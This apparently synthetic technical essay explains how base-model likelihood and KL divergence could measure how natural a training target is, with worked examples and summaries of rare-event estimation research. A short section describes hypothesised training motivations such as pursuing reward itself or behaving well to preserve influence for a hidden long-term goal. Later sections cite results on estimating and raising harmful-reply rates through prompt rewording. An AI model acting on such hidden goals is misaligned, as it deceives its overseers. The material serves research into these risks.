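# Base-model likelihood and KL divergence as measures of how natural a training target is

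## The question and the two measures

Base-model likelihood and KL divergence are candidate measures of how natural a behaviour is for a language model, meaning how little the model has to change before it behaves that way. Likelihood is the probability that the model already assigns to the behaviour its developers want to train. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is an average gap between the probabilities that two models assign to the same responses, here the current model and the model its developers hope to end up with.

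### A language model as a distribution over text

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives 44% to "all", 33% to "the", 15% to "your" and 8% to "that". Most English words take one token each, while a twelve-word German title by Einstein takes 27. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a special token that marks the end.

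Because the steps chain together, the model also gives a probability to every complete text. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) defines a language model in just this way, as a probability distribution over all finite strings of symbols. A string's probability is the product of each symbol's probability given the symbols before it, times the probability that the string ends there. The last factor is easy to overlook. Without it, the figure for the reply "Yes" would also count every longer reply that starts with "Yes". For a prompt x and a response y made of tokens y1 to yT, the last of them the end marker, the rule is

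π0(y | x) = π0(y1 | x) × π0(y2 | x, y1) × … × π0(yT | x, y1, …, yT−1).

The symbol π0 stands for the base model, the network that comes out of pretraining. Pretraining is the first stage of training, which adjusts the network's parameters to predict the next token across billions of tokens of web pages, books and code. A base model continues the text it is given, so it may continue an instruction instead of following it. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early case in which the prompt was a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and the model produced a similar request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

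In reinforcement learning, a policy, written π, is any rule that assigns probabilities to responses for each prompt. The base model and every fine-tuned version of it are policies, so they can be compared on equal terms. The comparison needs a stated starting point. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers who track how far a model drifts during reinforcement learning most often measure from a model that has already learned to follow instructions.

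Products of many probabilities shrink fast. A 200-token reply in which every token had probability 0.5 would have a probability of about 6 in 10^61. Logarithms avoid such tiny numbers by turning the product into a sum. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" then has 0.77, so the pair has 0.34. The natural logarithms are −0.82 and −0.26, which add up to −1.08. Natural logarithms are measured in nats. A difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability, and 2.3 nats make a factor of ten. Logarithms to base 2 give bits, at about 1.44 bits to the nat. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that the negative log-probability of a text, in bits, is the least information one must send so that somebody with the same model can reconstruct the text exactly. An improbable response therefore takes a lot of information to pick out from everything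 else the model might have written.

AI developers already use the same arithmetic to compare base models. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate a model's log-perplexity, which is the average negative natural log of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it as a shared measure for the whole industry and published OpenAI's figures, which cover 13 models scored on one fixed sample of OpenAI's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used those figures and found that log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

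That exercise compares models on the same text, whereas asking how natural a target is means comparing texts under the same model. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), different tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) and different data sets give different scores, so results from separate model families are hard to compare. A figure in nats for some behaviour likewise applies only to one model and one set of prompts.

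### Two ways of changing the model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example responses. Someone pairs each prompt with a response that shows the wanted behaviour, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make those responses more probable. This differs very little from pretraining. As Jurafsky and Martin describe it, the model still learns to predict the next token, but it trains only on the tokens of the response, given the instruction. One of their examples pairs a request to translate "No tenía lavandería" with the answer "It didn't have a laundry facility." Because the responses come from outside the model, they can include things it would almost never have written.

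In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model generates several responses to a prompt, and a scoring rule assigns each one a reward. The rule may be a program that checks the answer to a maths problem, or a second model trained to predict which replies people prefer. The update then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. "On-policy" means that the responses come from the model in its current state, so they change during training, and a behaviour that never appears in them is never rewarded.

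### How natural is this target?

How natural a target policy (the policy that training is meant to produce) is for a base model can differ a great deal between models of similar size. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) tested whether researchers could steer models towards rhetorical behaviours by intervening on their internal activations. The base version of Qwen-2.5-14B scored 3.05 on the study's scale, almost as high as the instruction-tuned version's 3.14. In the base version of Gemma-2-9B, the same kind of intervention hardly changed the output at any layer the researchers tried. The phrase "natural for language models" is therefore probably too loose to be useful. A bolder view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's abilities and later tuning only selects a style for using them. If that is right, most targets developers care about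 should be natural for any capable base model.

People who study which goals training instils have their own reason to want an answer before training starts. Reinforcement learning scores what a model does, and different motivations can lead to the same high-scoring behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists several that would do equally well in a simplified picture of training. A model might pursue reward itself. It might behave well to preserve its influence so that it can later pursue an unrelated long-term goal. Or it might have a patchwork of narrow drives that together produce high reward. If reward cannot separate these motivations, other factors must determine which one a model ends up with. The essay calls these factors "implicit priors" and includes habits left over from pretraining among them. Its author thinks that many current models finish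 reinforcement learning without picking up certain ways of gaming the reward because they never tried them during training, even though doing so would have increased their reward.

Waiting until after training to identify a model's motivation may not work, because its behaviour in training may not reveal it. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up essay, argues that very similar or even identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. A forecast from the base model would provide separate evidence about the motivation.

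Work on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave across many unrelated questions, suggests that a model contains information before fine-tuning that helps predict its behavior afterward. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's internal activations on the test questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answers would be after it. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* found that the makeup of the pretraining data shapes later misalignment. Neither finding concerns likelihood or KL divergence, and a single probability may or may not capture the useful information.

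### The two candidates in words

Likelihood is the simpler candidate measure. It is the share of the base model's responses to the relevant prompts that already show the target behaviour. The only thing we need to specify about the target is which responses count.

KL divergence compares two whole policies, so it needs a full description of the target: how often it shows the behaviour, and how it writes when it does. It is the average, over many responses drawn from the target policy, of how many nats more probable each response is under the target than under the base model. It is zero when the policies are identical and large when the target regularly produces responses that the base model would almost never give. Lambert points out that people say "KL distance" only for convenience, since it lacks the formal properties of a distance. In particular, averaging over the base model's responses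 instead of the target's generally gives a different number.

Suppose two policies both end every reply with a question. The first writes exactly as the base model does when it happens to end with a question. The second always ends with the same stock phrase, "Does that answer your question?" Likelihood is the same for both, because it measures how often the base model shows the behaviour, and the behaviour is the same. KL divergence is higher for the second policy, because it lacks the variety in how the base model asks.

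Researchers compute divergences for targets as well as for finished models. *SoFT* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that sets a minimum probability for the demonstrated token at each position in a response. If the base model assigns that token a lower probability, the target raises it to the minimum and keeps the base model's proportions among the other tokens. The divergence at each position depends only on how far the target raises that token's probability, and researchers can calculate it in nats before training.

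### Three example targets

Three targets mark out the range. The base rates are invented.

| Target | Base probability (invented) | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that end with a question | 5% | −3.0 nats |
| Replies in rhymed couplets | 1 in 100,000 | −11.5 nats |
| One fixed string of ten random tokens | about 1 in 10^47 | −108 nats |

The target in the last row is to answer every prompt with the same string of ten tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. If the base model spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary at every step, each token would have a negative log-likelihood of ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats, and the whole string would have 108. A real base model would on average assign such a string an even lower probability, because it concentrates probability on sensible continuations and leaves less for everything else.

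The gap between questions and couplets is 8.5 nats, a factor of 5,000. The gap between couplets and the random string is nearly 97 nats, a factor of about 10^42. Couplets are rare because people seldom answer questions in verse, although pretraining text contains plenty of it. Nothing in pretraining would lead the model to produce the random string.

### Three things "natural" can mean

So far, "natural" has meant *already likely*, meaning that the base model produces the behaviour, or something close to it, at a noticeable rate. People also call a behaviour natural if it is *easy to train*, needing only a few examples or a small change to the network. Sometimes they mean that it is *stable once trained*, so it persists through later training.

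There are some hints that these go together. *SliceFine* (2025) fine-tuned small slices of pretrained networks on six language tasks. Two paraphrase-recognition tasks reached high accuracy with the smallest slice, and the tuned models stayed close to the starting model in KL divergence. Judging sentiment and grammaticality gained from larger slices and moved the models further. But these models were classifiers choosing among a few labels, and the researchers measured the divergence after training, so the result is weaker than a prediction of how hard a task will be to learn.

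*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports that a reasoning skill becomes fragile under further fine-tuning when the model has learned it from repeated solutions. The study also measures how much less likely the trained model is than the base model to produce the base model's own reasoning, and examines whether this drop predicts that the skill will break. On maths problems, the drop is an estimate of a KL divergence averaged over the base model's responses. Even if it proves a good predictor, we would learn little from it about the divergence averaged over the target's responses.

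The random string shows how a target could be natural in one sense but not in another. Supervised fine-tuning can present the same ten tokens a thousand times, and there is no obvious reason a model should be slow to learn them. On-policy reinforcement learning that rewards only the exact string would give no reward until the model produced it by chance, at odds of 1 in 10^47. Likelihood and KL divergence directly measure whether a target is already likely. Only experiments can settle whether an unlikely target also takes a lot of training to learn, or is easy for later training to undo, and the answer may depend on the training method.

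## The probability of a behaviour, as opposed to the probability of a string

A behaviour such as answering in rhymed couplets takes in a vast number of different responses. Call the set of them A. For a prompt x, the behaviour probability is the sum of the base model's probabilities over every response in the set:

P0(A | x) = Σ π0(y | x), summed over all y in A.

P0(A | x) is the likelihood measure from the previous section, applied to a single prompt. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, write it as the average of a function that equals 1 when a response has the property in question and 0 otherwise, which makes it easier to estimate. Averaging P0(A | x) over a stated set of prompts gives P0(A). The invented base rates for questions and couplets in the earlier table were values of P0(A). The random string was the only target in that table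 for which the set A contained a single response.

The sum includes every member of A, so it is at least as large as the probability of any one of them. If a single couplet reply is likely, the behaviour is at least that likely. But the behaviour can also be likely when a particular couplet is unlikely, so one string's low probability is very weak evidence about the behaviour. People may still use one string as a stand-in because the model can compute its probability in a single pass, while the sum usually has far too many terms to add up.

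### How paraphrases split the probability

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, studied the problem in multiple-choice tests. One question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath". Much of the model's probability goes to "Bathtub", which is not an option, and "Puddle" can score higher than the right answer. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the lost probability as the total probability of all the synonyms minus that of the listed string.

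Even near-identical answers can differ greatly in probability. When asked why a bar closed, GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. If those are natural logarithms, the first answer was about 55 times as likely as the second. Holtzman and colleagues then reversed the order, scoring the same sentence about the bar closing given each explanation. Both scores were about −12. The model apparently treated the two explanations as equally good, and the gap came from the wording.

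The effect is much larger for longer responses. Suppose the base model ends 10% of its replies to some prompt with a question, and each of these replies contains 27 places where the model picks between two equally likely wordings. If every combination of wordings still ends with a question, 2^27, or about 134 million, different replies share the 10% equally, and each has a probability of about 7.5 in 10 billion. The log-probability of the behaviour is −2.3 nats, while that of each string is −21.0. Using a single string to represent the behaviour would therefore make ending with a question look much less natural than answering in couplets, which was at −11.5 in the earlier table, even though ending with a question is 10,000 times as common.

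The difference between −2.3 and −21.0 has an exact meaning. Average the negative log-probability of the strings in A, weighting each by how often the base model produces it, and the result is

−ln P0(A | x) + H,

where H is the entropy of the base model's responses within A, a measure of how varied they are. In the example H is the logarithm of 134 million, or 18.7 nats. A string's likelihood therefore mixes up how rare a behaviour is with how many ways there are of doing it, and for free-form text the second term will usually be the larger.

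### What dividing by length repairs and breaks

Length makes this worse, because each extra choice of wording halves the probability of every string in the example but leaves the behaviour's probability at 10%. The standard fix is to use the average log-probability per token, as log-perplexity does.

Averaging sometimes helps a lot. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a passage, the largest GPT-3 model scored 57.6% when Holtzman and colleagues ranked answers by raw probability and 77.2% when they ranked by the average. They suggest this may be because the model gives slightly too much probability to irrelevant tokens at every step, so long answers lose more than they should, or because longer answers tend to have wording that is rarer in general. But averaging lowered the score from 73.5% to 67.0% on easy school science questions, many of which have stock phrases as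 answers.

A more basic objection to judging naturalness by the average is that the average is no longer the log-probability of anything. If every token has probability 0.5, a ten-token reply and a hundred-token reply have the same average, but the base model would write the first about once in 1,000 samples and the second about once in 10^30. Adding up the averages over A also does not recover P0(A).

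Averaging can also hide a single improbable token that makes the whole reply unlikely. For example, a 100-token reply might open with a token that has a probability of one in a million, followed by tokens that each have a probability of 0.99. The average is 0.15 nats per token, which looks like very ordinary text, and adding more predictable sentences would lower it further. The base model would still produce the reply less than once in a million attempts.

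Holtzman and colleagues prefer to divide the answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic cue such as "because", which cancels out how rare the wording is. With the largest GPT-3, this method won or tied on 62.5% of the data sets. But it measures how much the question raises the answer's probability, and a model may rarely write an answer even when the question makes it much more likely. Splitting also doesn't fully explain errors in multiple choice. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* found that moving probability onto the listed answers does not reliably help. It also points out that splitting cannot change the model's choice when the unlisted strings hold less probability than the gap between the top two options. By contrast, every missing paraphrase makes the total for P0(A) too low.

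### What the average over prompts hides

Two hypothetical base models answer the same 1,000 prompts. Model V answers each prompt in verse 1% of the time. Model W always answers ten of the prompts in verse and never the other 990. P0(A) is 1% for both. A developer who drew 500 responses per prompt would find verse on nearly every prompt with model V but on only ten with model W, and drawing more responses from W would not add to those ten.

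*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses two summaries that distinguish the models. The worst-query risk is the highest P0(A | x) among the prompts, which is 1% for model V and 100% for model W. The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts for which P0(A | x) exceeds some threshold. At a threshold of one half, it is zero for V and 1% for W. The paper also computes an aggregate risk, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once when each prompt gets one response, which is again almost the same for the two models. In the paper's experiments, the aggregate risk could be high even when no single prompt had a high probability. Reporting both the mean and the spread of P0(A | x) seems like the minimum.

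### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

One can estimate the probability of a common behaviour by sampling responses and counting how many show it. (A related measure is pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k samples solves.) Counting stops working once the probability falls below about one over the number of samples. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) report in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that reliably estimating a probability of one in 100,000 takes around a million samples. Most work on the problem comes from safety research, where the rare behaviour is a harmful reply and the model is often a safety-trained chat model, but the same arithmetic applies to a base model.

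This line of work starts with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which compares two approaches to estimating the share of prompts on which a model outputs one chosen token. Wu and Hilton draw prompts at random from a distribution p and have the model always output its most probable next token, so each prompt contributes either 0 or 1 to the average.

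**Importance sampling** draws prompts from another distribution, q, under which the chosen token turns up more often. Each hit then counts with weight p(x)/q(x), so a hit on a prompt that q makes 1,000 times as common counts for a thousandth. The average of the weighted hits is an unbiased estimate of the original probability. Wu and Hilton build q in two ways:

- Their gradient method, ITGIS, estimates how much each possible token at each position of the prompt would raise the chosen token's score. It makes the helpful tokens more common, then repeats the estimate under the new distribution.
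- Their random-walk method, MHIS, changes a prompt one token at a time and accepts or rejects each change so that the walk spends most of its time on prompts with a high score. It can pick up tokens that work only in combination.

**Activation extrapolation** can estimate the probability of an output without finding a prompt that triggers it. The better of its two versions, QLD, records the model's last internal activations on n random prompts and rescales them so that their components are uncorrelated. It then finds the direction in which the smallest shift would produce the chosen token, and splits each activation into a part along that direction and a remainder. Pairing every part with every remainder gives n² synthetic activations, and the estimate is the fraction that would produce the token. This assumes that the part and the remainder are independent, which is a stronger condition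 than being uncorrelated.

The test used transformers of one, two and four layers, eight prompt distributions and, for most distributions, 256 chosen tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Each method had about 65,000 model calls, while the reference values took 4.3 billion. On the four-layer model, the mean squared error in log-probability was 2.8 for the random walk, 4.0 for the gradient method and 5.0 for QLD, compared with 7.0 for always guessing the best constant. In terms of probability, the random walk was typically off by a factor of about five, QLD by about nine and the constant by about fourteen.

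Those figures make the methods look somewhat better than they are, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to the known answers. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those answers in practice, and show that the importance samplers often return exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton also give an argument in principle for extrapolation. They imagine a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Searching for an input with a given hash is hopeless, but estimating the hash's probability is easy if one treats the output as random.

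### From random prompts to random responses

P0(A | x) is defined for a fixed prompt, so importance sampling has to alter the model instead of the prompts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) do this by steering. They take the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless examples and add it to the activations during generation. They then weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. On 313 harmful requests and five chat models, estimates from 1,000 steered samples mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones, and across their benchmarks the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report estimates around 10^−4 from 500 samples, but at that probability 10,000 ordinary samples contain only about one harmful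 reply, so the comparison is weak where the method would be most useful.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of even rarer events by training a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty that keeps it close to the original. The paper tests this method on more than 300 events that have independent reference values, including some as rare as 10^−9. For events below 10^−7 on GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates from 128 samples fell within an average of 1.2 orders of magnitude of the truth, a factor of about 16. Any altered model may produce the behaviour in one way and neglect others that the original model uses. The estimate will then usually be too low, and the samples may not reveal the error.

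An older approach, which comes from physical simulation, is to reach a rare event in stages. A probability of one in a billion is the product of nine steps of one in ten, and each step is easy to measure. Parulekar and Liu adapt this to a language model's activations, still on Wu and Hilton's benchmark:

1. Fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the recorded activations and start with a population drawn from it.
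2. Score each activation by how far the chosen token's score is above or below its best rival's.
3. Set a threshold from the population's current scores, record the fraction above it and discard the rest.
4. Copy the survivors, and move the copies about at random without letting any fall below the threshold.
5. Repeat until the chosen token wins, then multiply the recorded fractions.

This had a lower squared error in log-probability than QLD at all three model sizes. QLD did better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, because it tends to overestimate. QLD also depends on the fitted distribution resembling the real activations far out in the tail, where there is little data to check it.

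Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to responses, and their method is the closest match to P0(A | x). They start many responses from one prompt, each with an equal share of the total weight, and let the model extend each by a few tokens. They group the partial responses by the model's internal activations and, later in the response, by a classifier's score. Each group then gets about the same number of continuations, with weights adjusted to keep the group's total the same. The estimate is the total weight of the final responses that show the behaviour. Every token comes from the original model, and the estimate is unbiased however they choose the groups.

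On a small story-writing model, the estimated probability of a toxic story from ordinary sampling was 1.24 × 10^−5. With 14,336 samples per run, one version of the new method averaged 1.29 × 10^−5. This close match is weak evidence of accuracy, because the spread between runs was 2.0 × 10^−5, larger than the estimate, and the reference value rests on only about 13 toxic stories in a million. The reported gain over ordinary sampling was roughly a factor of two. When the groups were chosen at random, 91% of runs returned zero.

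### Extrapolating to the most susceptible prompts

Jones and colleagues instead estimate the highest P0(A | x) that would turn up among many more prompts than they can test. They measure the probability p for each of a few hundred prompts and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). They keep the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach it. To forecast the highest score among 90,000 prompts, for example, they extend the line to a share of one in 90,000, then convert the resulting score back to a probability. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample are distributed.

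They tested this on two Claude models and their base models, using requests for instructions for 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, some of the others must have been very far off to bring the average error to 1.7.

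In most of these experiments the "behaviour" was one exact sentence, chosen because its probability is easy to compute. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this misses correct instructions in a different word order. In a smaller test they sampled 100 to 500 responses per prompt and counted those that contained a keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, though the probabilities in that test were much larger and so easier to forecast.

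### What the number depends on

Even a perfect estimate of P0(A) holds only for a particular wording of the prompt. Angell and colleagues tested chat models on 309 harmful requests, using another model to reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the models being tested. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most effective rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. This change of 12 nats is larger than the gap between questions and couplets in the earlier table. A base model may well be even more sensitive to wording, since it has to infer from the text alone that it should answer. A behaviour probability therefore needs to be reported with its exact template, and preferably with the range of probabilities across several templates.

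The probability of a behaviour also depends on the decoding temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before each token is drawn. Temperature 1 leaves them unchanged. Temperature 0.5 squares them and rescales the results to sum to one, so a behaviour that depends on a single choice with a 10% chance appears 1.2% of the time. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, so the behaviour either always appears or never does. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of their requests harmfully at temperature 0. At temperature 1, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply in 10,000 tries. Much of that difference comes from the number of tries, but a researcher who looked only at the temperature-0 reply would have estimated most of those probabilities as zero.

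In practice, a classifier usually decides which responses belong to A, and the probability depends on where its threshold is set. When Liu and colleagues lowered their toxicity threshold from 5 to 3 on one story prompt, the probability of a toxic response rose from 4.4 × 10^−5 to 2.9 × 10^−4. Classifier errors matter even more for rare behaviours. Suppose a couplet detector wrongly flags one in 1,000 ordinary replies. If the true probability of a couplet is one in 100,000, couplets would appear about 100 times as common as they are, with a log-probability of −6.9 nats instead of −11.5, and almost all the flagged replies would be prose.

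## The KL distance to a target policy

Unlike P0(A), KL divergence depends on everything that the target policy writes. For a prompt x, the target-to-base divergence is

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y | x) × ln [π(y | x) / π0(y | x)],

summed over all responses y. The base-to-target divergence swaps the two policies:

KL(π0‖π) = Σ π0(y | x) × ln [π0(y | x) / π(y | x)].

Both are positive unless the policies are identical. For a set of prompts, researchers usually report the average.

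The exact KL divergence is a sum over infinitely many possible responses, so researchers estimate it by sampling responses from the policy named first and averaging their log ratios. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, did this for GPT-2, a small model that already wrote film reviews, after tuning it to write positive ones. The tuned model was 6.76 nats from the original, so a typical review it wrote was about 860 times as probable under the tuned model as under the original.

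Many papers call the two directions "forward" and "reverse", but not consistently, so it is safer to say which policy generates the text. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) uses "forward" for KL(π0‖π). *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) puts the new model first and the original second, and calls that order "forward" in one place and "reverse" in another.

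### What each direction punishes

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes how the two directions differ when the starting model is the reference. Base-to-target divergence penalizes a policy for giving too little probability to responses the reference model produces, while target-to-base divergence discourages responses that are unlikely under the reference model.

The two can rank the same targets in opposite orders. Suppose, as before, that the base model ends 5% of its replies with a question and writes 1 in 100,000 in couplets, and that no reply does both. One target ends only one reply in a million with a question. Another answers in couplets 5% of the time. Both leave the proportions among all other replies unchanged.

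| Target | Target-to-base | Base-to-target |
|---|---|---|
| Almost never ends with a question | 0.05 nats | 0.49 nats |
| Answers in couplets 5% of the time | 0.38 nats | 0.05 nats |

Almost everything the question-avoiding target writes is also common in the base model's output, so its target-to-base divergence is tiny. Its base-to-target divergence is larger because it makes a fairly common kind of reply 50,000 times rarer. The couplet target has the larger divergence in the target-to-base direction, because it writes couplets 5,000 times as often as the base model does. Couplets are so rare in the base model's output that they barely affect the base-to-target divergence, which is an average over that output.

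If the first target never asked a question, its base-to-target divergence would be infinite, because the base model sometimes asks questions and the target would give those replies zero probability. The divergence is also infinite for any target that always shows some behaviour, unless the base model always shows it too. Base-to-target divergence therefore can't distinguish "always end with a question" from "always answer in couplets", and is a poor measure of how natural such targets are.

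Target-to-base divergence doesn't have this problem. The usual objective for reinforcement learning on language models also subtracts this divergence, multiplied by a coefficient, from the reward. Base-to-target divergence may be better suited to studying what training destroys. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones and measured how much it forgot about classifying pictures of clothing. Base-to-target divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting and target-to-base divergence explained 93%, though this is a small gap in a toy experiment.

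### Splitting the distance over tokens

A response's probability is a product over its tokens, so the log ratio for a whole response is a sum of log ratios for single tokens. Averaging that sum gives the chain rule:

KL(π‖π0) = Σt E [ KL( π(· | x, y<t) ‖ π0(· | x, y<t) ) ].

Here y<t is the opening of a response, meaning the tokens before position t. The dot is the next token, and E is an average over openings sampled from the target policy. At each position, the formula compares the two policies' probabilities for the next token given the same opening. Positions after the end of a response add nothing.

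No term in the sum can be negative, so ordinary text later in a response never offsets a strange beginning. But a strange beginning need not make the later terms large, because the base model conditions on it when predicting the rest. Suppose a target starts every reply with a word to which the base model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000, and then continues exactly as the base model would. The divergence is 6.9 nats at the first position and zero afterwards. For the random string of ten tokens, it is 10.8 nats at every position. Where the divergence falls in real fine-tuned models has to be measured.

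Amini and colleagues use the chain rule to get better estimates of the KL divergence. At each position, they compute the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary instead of recording the log ratio of the one token the model drew. The estimate is still unbiased and, unlike the ordinary one, can't be negative. In the film-review test, with one response per prompt, its standard deviation was 0.11 nats, compared with 0.16 for the ordinary estimate.

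### The closest policy that always shows the behaviour

Many policies always show A. One could repeat the same couplet every time, and another could write a new one. The base model conditioned on A, written π0(· | x, A), is the closest of these policies to the base model. It gives each response in A the probability π0(y | x) / P0(A | x) and every other response zero. We can sample from it by drawing responses from the base model until one shows A and keeping that one.

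The proof takes a few lines. Let π be any policy that always shows A. For every response y in A,

π0(y | x) = P0(A | x) × π0(y | x, A).

Put this into the definition of the divergence. The factor P0(A | x) is the same for every response, so it comes out of the average:

KL(π‖π0) = KL( π ‖ π0(· | x, A) ) − ln P0(A | x).

The last term doesn't depend on π. The divergence before it can't be negative, and it is zero only if π is the conditioned base model. The smallest possible distance is therefore −ln P0(A | x), and only the conditioned base model reaches it.

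Shenfeld and colleagues prove the result in this form. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Dymetman calls the conditioned base model the "filtered model" and traces the geometry behind the result to Imre Csiszár's 1975 work.

This identity connects the two candidate measures. Each log-probability in the first table of targets, with its sign changed, is the distance to the closest policy that always shows the behaviour. For couplets, that distance is 11.5 nats. Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2 to include a given word in every text. GPT-2 originally used the most frequent of their words, "US", in about 7 texts per 1,000 and the least frequent, "amusing", in about 6 per 100,000. The closest policies that always include the given word were therefore between 5.0 and 9.7 nats from GPT-2.

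Forbidding a rare behaviour requires only a very small KL divergence from the base model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise behave normally. If 2% of the base model's replies contain a curse, the other 98% already comply, and the closest policy that never curses is 0.02 nats from the base model.

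The identity holds separately for each prompt, which matters when the base rate varies between prompts. The hypothetical models V and W both answered in verse 1% of the time overall. V did so at the same rate on every prompt, while W always did so on ten prompts out of 1,000 and never on the rest. The policy that always answers in verse is 4.6 nats from V and infinitely far from W. If W instead answered in verse one time in a billion on the other 990 prompts, the distance would average 20.5 nats. The KL distance averages the logarithms of the probabilities, so most of it comes from prompts on which the behaviour is nearly absent.

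### Settling for less than always

Developers rarely need a behaviour in every single response. Write p for the base model's rate P0(A | x), and let the target show A at a rate q. The closest such policy uses the conditioned base model for a share q of its responses and the base model conditioned on not showing A for the rest. Its distance is

q ln (q / p) + (1 − q) ln [(1 − q) / (1 − p)].

If the base model shows A with probability p = 0.01 and the target policy shows it with probability q = 0.9, the two terms are 4.05 and −0.23, so the KL divergence is about 3.8 nats. It would be 4.6 nats for a target that always shows A and 1.6 nats for one that shows it half the time.

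Raising the success rate from 90% to 100% adds about 0.8 nats, almost twice the average increase per ten percentage points up to 90%. The total still stays finite, and a developer who accepts 90% instead of 100% reduces the distance by only about a sixth. For couplets, the same change lowers the distance from 11.5 nats to 10.0. An ambiguous success rate therefore affects the ranking of targets much less than a base rate that is wrong by a factor of 100.

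Khalifa and colleagues started with a model that wrote 7.4% of its biographies about women and set a target of 50%. Of the policies that meet this target, the one closest to the original model makes each biography of a woman 12.5 times as probable relative to the others and keeps the proportions within each group. Its KL divergence from the original model is 0.65 nats, compared with 2.6 nats for a model that writes only about women. After training, their model reached about 36%, which shows that a particular training method can fall short of a target even when the target is close.

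Their general result also covers several requirements at once, such as a rate for women together with rates for different professions. Of the policies that meet all the requirements, one is closest to the base model. Any other such policy's distance from the base model equals the closest policy's distance plus the divergence between the two policies. The proof above is the special case with a single requirement of 100%.

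### What else the target changes

A full accounting needs to include how the target behaves within A and outside it. Split each probability into the chance of the relevant group and the chance of the response within that group. The logarithm then splits too, and averaging over the target's responses gives

KL(π‖π0) = q ln (q / p) + (1 − q) ln [(1 − q) / (1 − p)]
+ q × KL( π(· | x, A) ‖ π0(· | x, A) )
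+ (1 − q) × KL( π(· | x, not A) ‖ π0(· | x, not A) ).

The first line is the divergence due to changing how often A occurs, the second is due to changing how the model carries out A, and the third is due to changing what it does when A doesn't occur. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same split for the base-to-target direction, with correct answers as A and the base model's rates replacing q and 1 − q as weights. Its proposed penalty keeps only the divergence within the correct answers, so becoming correct more often does not by itself increase the penalty.

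An example from Dymetman is small enough to work out by hand. A base model has five possible responses with probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first three are valid. It is therefore valid half the time. Four candidate policies come out as follows, with rounded figures:

| Policy | Valid | Cost of the rate | Cost of the manner | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model conditioned on validity | 100% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
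| Always the first response | 100% | 0.69 | 1.61 | 2.30 |
| Conditioned model with 7% invalid responses | 93% | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Gives the third response 88% of the time | 98% | 0.60 | 0.63 | 1.22 |

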